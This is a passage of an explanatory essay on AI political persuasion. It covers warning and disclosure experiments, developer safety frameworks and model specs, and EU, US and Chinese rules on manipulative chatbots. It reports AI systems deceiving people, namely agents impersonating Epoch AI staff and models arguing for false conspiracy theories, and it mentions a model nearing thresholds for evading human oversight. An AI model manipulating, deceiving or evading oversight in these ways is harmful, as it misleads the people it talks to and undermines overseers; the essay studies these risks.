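But it isn't certain which part of the card mattered. The researchers had told all three groups that the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the people with no notice had some idea of its purpose and still moved by 12.6 points. Perhaps people needed to see exactly what the chatbot would do, or perhaps the order to conceal its goal made them suspicious.

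Participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Disclosing its purpose therefore makes a campaign somewhat less persuasive and does some harm to its reputation, so it has reasons not to disclose it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could lie about its instructions.

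### A warning that doesn't depend on the persuader

An influence operation won't publish its instructions, even if the law requires it to. A general warning about AI persuasion could still help, because a school or an election authority can give it without the persuader's cooperation.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants read it before talking with a model that argued against their existing view. For people near the middle of the scale, the model argued for a randomly chosen side.

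In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the model's effect by 1.8 points on a scale that combined four opinion questions with a choice between two charities. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, with a confidence interval from 37 to 60 per cent.

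The researchers calculated the 48 per cent figure by dividing each reduction by the shift in its own comparison group, then averaging the results. It therefore doesn't match the pooled reduction in points, which was only 2.1. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and 48 per cent of that would be about 4 points. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed. It is fair to say that the warning helped and that "about half" is a rough estimate.

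Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Still, the result suggests that a reminder at the right moment may provide most of the protection, even if it doesn't mention the particular campaign.

Nobody knows how long a warning keeps working. Both research teams warned people immediately before the conversation, when they were most likely to have the warning in mind. A lesson at school might wear off before the next election, and people may stop reading a notice that appears above every chat.

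### Does it also weaken good arguments?

A protection against manipulation can work by making people harder to persuade of anything, true or false. For example, if a warning halved the effect of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories, the warning could leave the public worse informed.

The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But neither team tested whether warned participants resisted weak or false arguments more than strong and true ones. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political questions usually had reasonable arguments on both sides, and that the warning might work differently when one side has the facts wrong. Telling the model to make only accurate claims left debunking as effective as before, but this protection works only if the persuader agrees to it.

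These experiments may also underestimate how well disclosure protects people, because participants had to stay for at least two or three exchanges. In ordinary life, someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to change her mind can leave the conversation before it persuades her.

### Stories and events

None of these researchers tested a notice on a story. The closest evidence comes from the housing experiment, in which the model used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The researchers found no sign that the warning's effect varied in size across their tests.

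An AI label might do more for a story than for an argument. Readers can judge an argument about concrete without knowing who made it, but a first-person account of surviving a flood is evidence only if someone actually lived through it. With an AI label, readers on ChangeMyView would have known that the trauma survivor they were answering didn't exist. A label would help much less with a true story about a family who lost their home, because the family is real and the problem is that the campaign picked an unusual case.

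Disclosing that story's purpose might lead readers to ask why the campaign chose this family, but it probably wouldn't remove the story's effect. Musolff and colleagues found that stories can influence even people who know the stories are irrelevant.

Both kinds of notice are hard to apply to a steered event, because there may be nothing to attach them to. If a model advises the council to hold the dam hearing in the last week before the vote, residents never see any AI-written text. They hear a real engineer answer real questions. A useful notice would have to tell them who chose the date and why. Otherwise, the council would have to commit to a calendar before anyone knew which date would suit which side. For a staged vigil, the notice could name whoever paid for the candles. For a public trial of a warning system, it would have to include how often a useless system would pass. These measures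 seem sensible, but nobody has tested whether they protect people from AI-steered events.

### What developers test for

Some developers measure the danger of manipulation before they release a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The level for manipulation concerns highly manipulative models whose misuse could reasonably lead to large-scale harm.

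If a model reaches the level, Google has to apply safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to outsiders. Google can take rival models into account, so it may conclude that its own release adds little risk if other companies already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. This reasoning is logical for each company, but if they all follow it, a single careless release could lower the standard for everyone.

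The level covers only part of the problem. Google DeepMind (2026) calls it exploratory and limits it to changing beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions between people and AI. A chatbot that campaigns for the dam could fall within it, but a serial about the family below the dam apparently wouldn't, because viewers watch it without talking to a model. The timing of the hearing apparently wouldn't either.

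Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outsiders. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's summary, which says Google couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The summary doesn't list manipulation, which implies that Google considered the model safely below its threshold for manipulation. The report also evaluates safeguards against cyber and biological misuse but has no similar section for manipulation.

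A model below Google's threshold may still manipulate people, because the threshold concerns the capacity to cause harm on a large scale, not the willingness to deceive. The agents that posed as Epoch AI's employees in October showed that willingness, and according to Trajectory Labs, they ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses. OpenAI went the other way. Its Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Google's, originally tracked persuasion, but the revision of April 2025 removed it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

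The revised framework limits tracking to risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change in public opinion is neither, at least at first. That condition makes sense for a procedure meant to prevent sudden catastrophes, but it means the framework isn't designed to detect influence that might do its damage over several years.

### How developers tell models to behave

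Developers also write down how they want a model to treat the people it talks to. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The constitution rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, a practice called paltering that claim-by-claim fact-checking misses.

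Anthropic adds a version of the publicity test. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable revealing, or that the person would be upset to discover. But the honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. Writing a one-sided essay on request doesn't break them, so Claude could still write the dam campaign manager's leaflet.

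The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts. They also forbid it from helping to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or groups by exploiting their characteristics, but they allow general persuasive political writing.

Targeting people's weaknesses is objectionable whether or not it works. But in the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to the individual added far less persuasive power than telling a model to use facts. OpenAI's rule is therefore an odd protection against persuasion, because it restricts tailoring while any campaign can still use the more effective method.

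Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for false theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 usually didn't. The research organisation FAR.AI has tested how readily models try to persuade people on dangerous or conspiratorial subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. The follow-up found that GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. A developer's latest model may therefore behave differently from the one that outsiders last checked.

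### What the EU bans

The most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose the dam is in an EU country. The campaign's chatbot makes up an inspection report predicting that the dam will burst this winter and shows it to a resident. She believes it and quickly sells her house for €80,000 less than it is worth. The table compares her case with the article's conditions, all of which must be met.

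| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | The resident's case |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | The campaign uses a chatbot |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The chatbot presents an invented report as real |
| The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | She can't weigh the sale properly while she believes the report |
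| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | She sells her house |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group | She loses €80,000 |

The campaign would probably have broken the law. It wanted her vote and never meant to cost her money, but according to the Act's introductory recitals, nobody has to intend the harm. The company or campaign using the system can be responsible even if the system chose the deception itself, which avoids much of the argument over whose ends an AI is serving.

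Now suppose she keeps the house but votes for the new dam because of the report. The chatbot has deceived her just as badly and has changed her decision, but significant harm is harder to show. The recitals mention health and financial interests in particular, and her share of the dam's cost might be €60 a year in tax. A court could add up the cost to the whole town, since the article covers harm to groups, or decide that a vote won by deception is itself a significant harm, but it's not certain that it would do either.

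Slight influence is more likely to escape the rules. Suppose the chatbot frightens people a little without inventing anything, and support for the dam rises from 49 to 51 per cent. That decides the vote, but the campaign can say that nobody's judgement was *appreciably* impaired, and no resident can show that she was among the two in a hundred who switched. The campaign is best placed to measure the effect and has no reason to publish the result.

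Influence that builds up over time isn't exempt, because the recitals refer to harms that accumulate, but proof is again difficult. Each message in a ten-year series might be too mild to impair anyone's judgement, and by the end it would be hard to say what people would have thought without the messages. It also isn't clear that the AI writing tools that shift the opinions in people's posts use a "purposefully manipulative" technique if nobody designed the bias, even if the combined effect on public opinion is large.

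A court could call the forty true statements about cracks and leaks deceptive because they leave out the engineers' reassuring conclusion. The campaign would answer that every advocate selects facts, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The outcome might depend on whether the chatbot had presented itself as a campaigner or a neutral adviser.

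The article almost certainly doesn't cover the early hearing. The council used an AI system to pick the date, but that system deployed no technique on the residents, and what they heard was true.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. A law that punished every slight or selective influence would give officials dangerous power over political argument. Article 5 deals with serious harm to identifiable people much better than with small effects on a whole public.

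### Disclosure rules in Europe

Other European rules rely mainly on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It also requires disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gave some existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output but kept the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. This kind of notice made no difference in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, though people may have other good reasons for wanting to know.

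Those researchers see a better model in the EU's regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain how they chose them. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but the same principle would require a campaign's chatbot to reveal its sponsor, its side and its instructions.

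The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027.

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework, so it must still assess the risk.

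### Campaign chatbots in the United States

Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, CBS News reported before the midterms. Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. A campaign can comply by clearly disclosing the bot.

More than half the states also regulate deepfakes in election messages, usually by requiring a label or restricting them shortly before a vote. These laws mostly cover fake pictures, video and sound, so they don't apply to a chatbot that argues in text, honestly or not. They can also be challenged as limits on free speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds.

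A formal disclosure can leave people unaware that they are talking to a machine. In a demonstration that CBS News tried, the chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". That names the campaign, but many voters would assume an agent is a person. When the journalists asked whether they were talking to a campaign worker, the chatbot described itself as a digital assistant.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't necessarily make them guarded. Santalucia of Vector Political described a woman who learned at the start that she was talking to a digital assistant. After 30 to 45 minutes, she began telling it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and she later said she had never shared the story with anyone. Campaigns can read such conversations in full, but it isn't clear that she knew who else might read what she wrote. A rule that only requires an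 AI to identify itself wouldn't require anyone to tell her.

### China's rules for human-like AI

China has regulated the relationship between people and chatbots more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from manipulating users' emotions or misleading them into unreasonable decisions. It also required them to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

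This approach suits a danger that Article 5 handles badly, that of a familiar character who talks to someone every evening for months and gains their trust. A rule about emotional manipulation can apply even if no single conversation does significant harm.

But the draft also prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and the government decides what counts as a danger or a rumour. The same government has people praise it on social media under false names. Rules for companies can protect users from a manipulative chatbot while leaving them open to manipulation by the government that enforces the rules.
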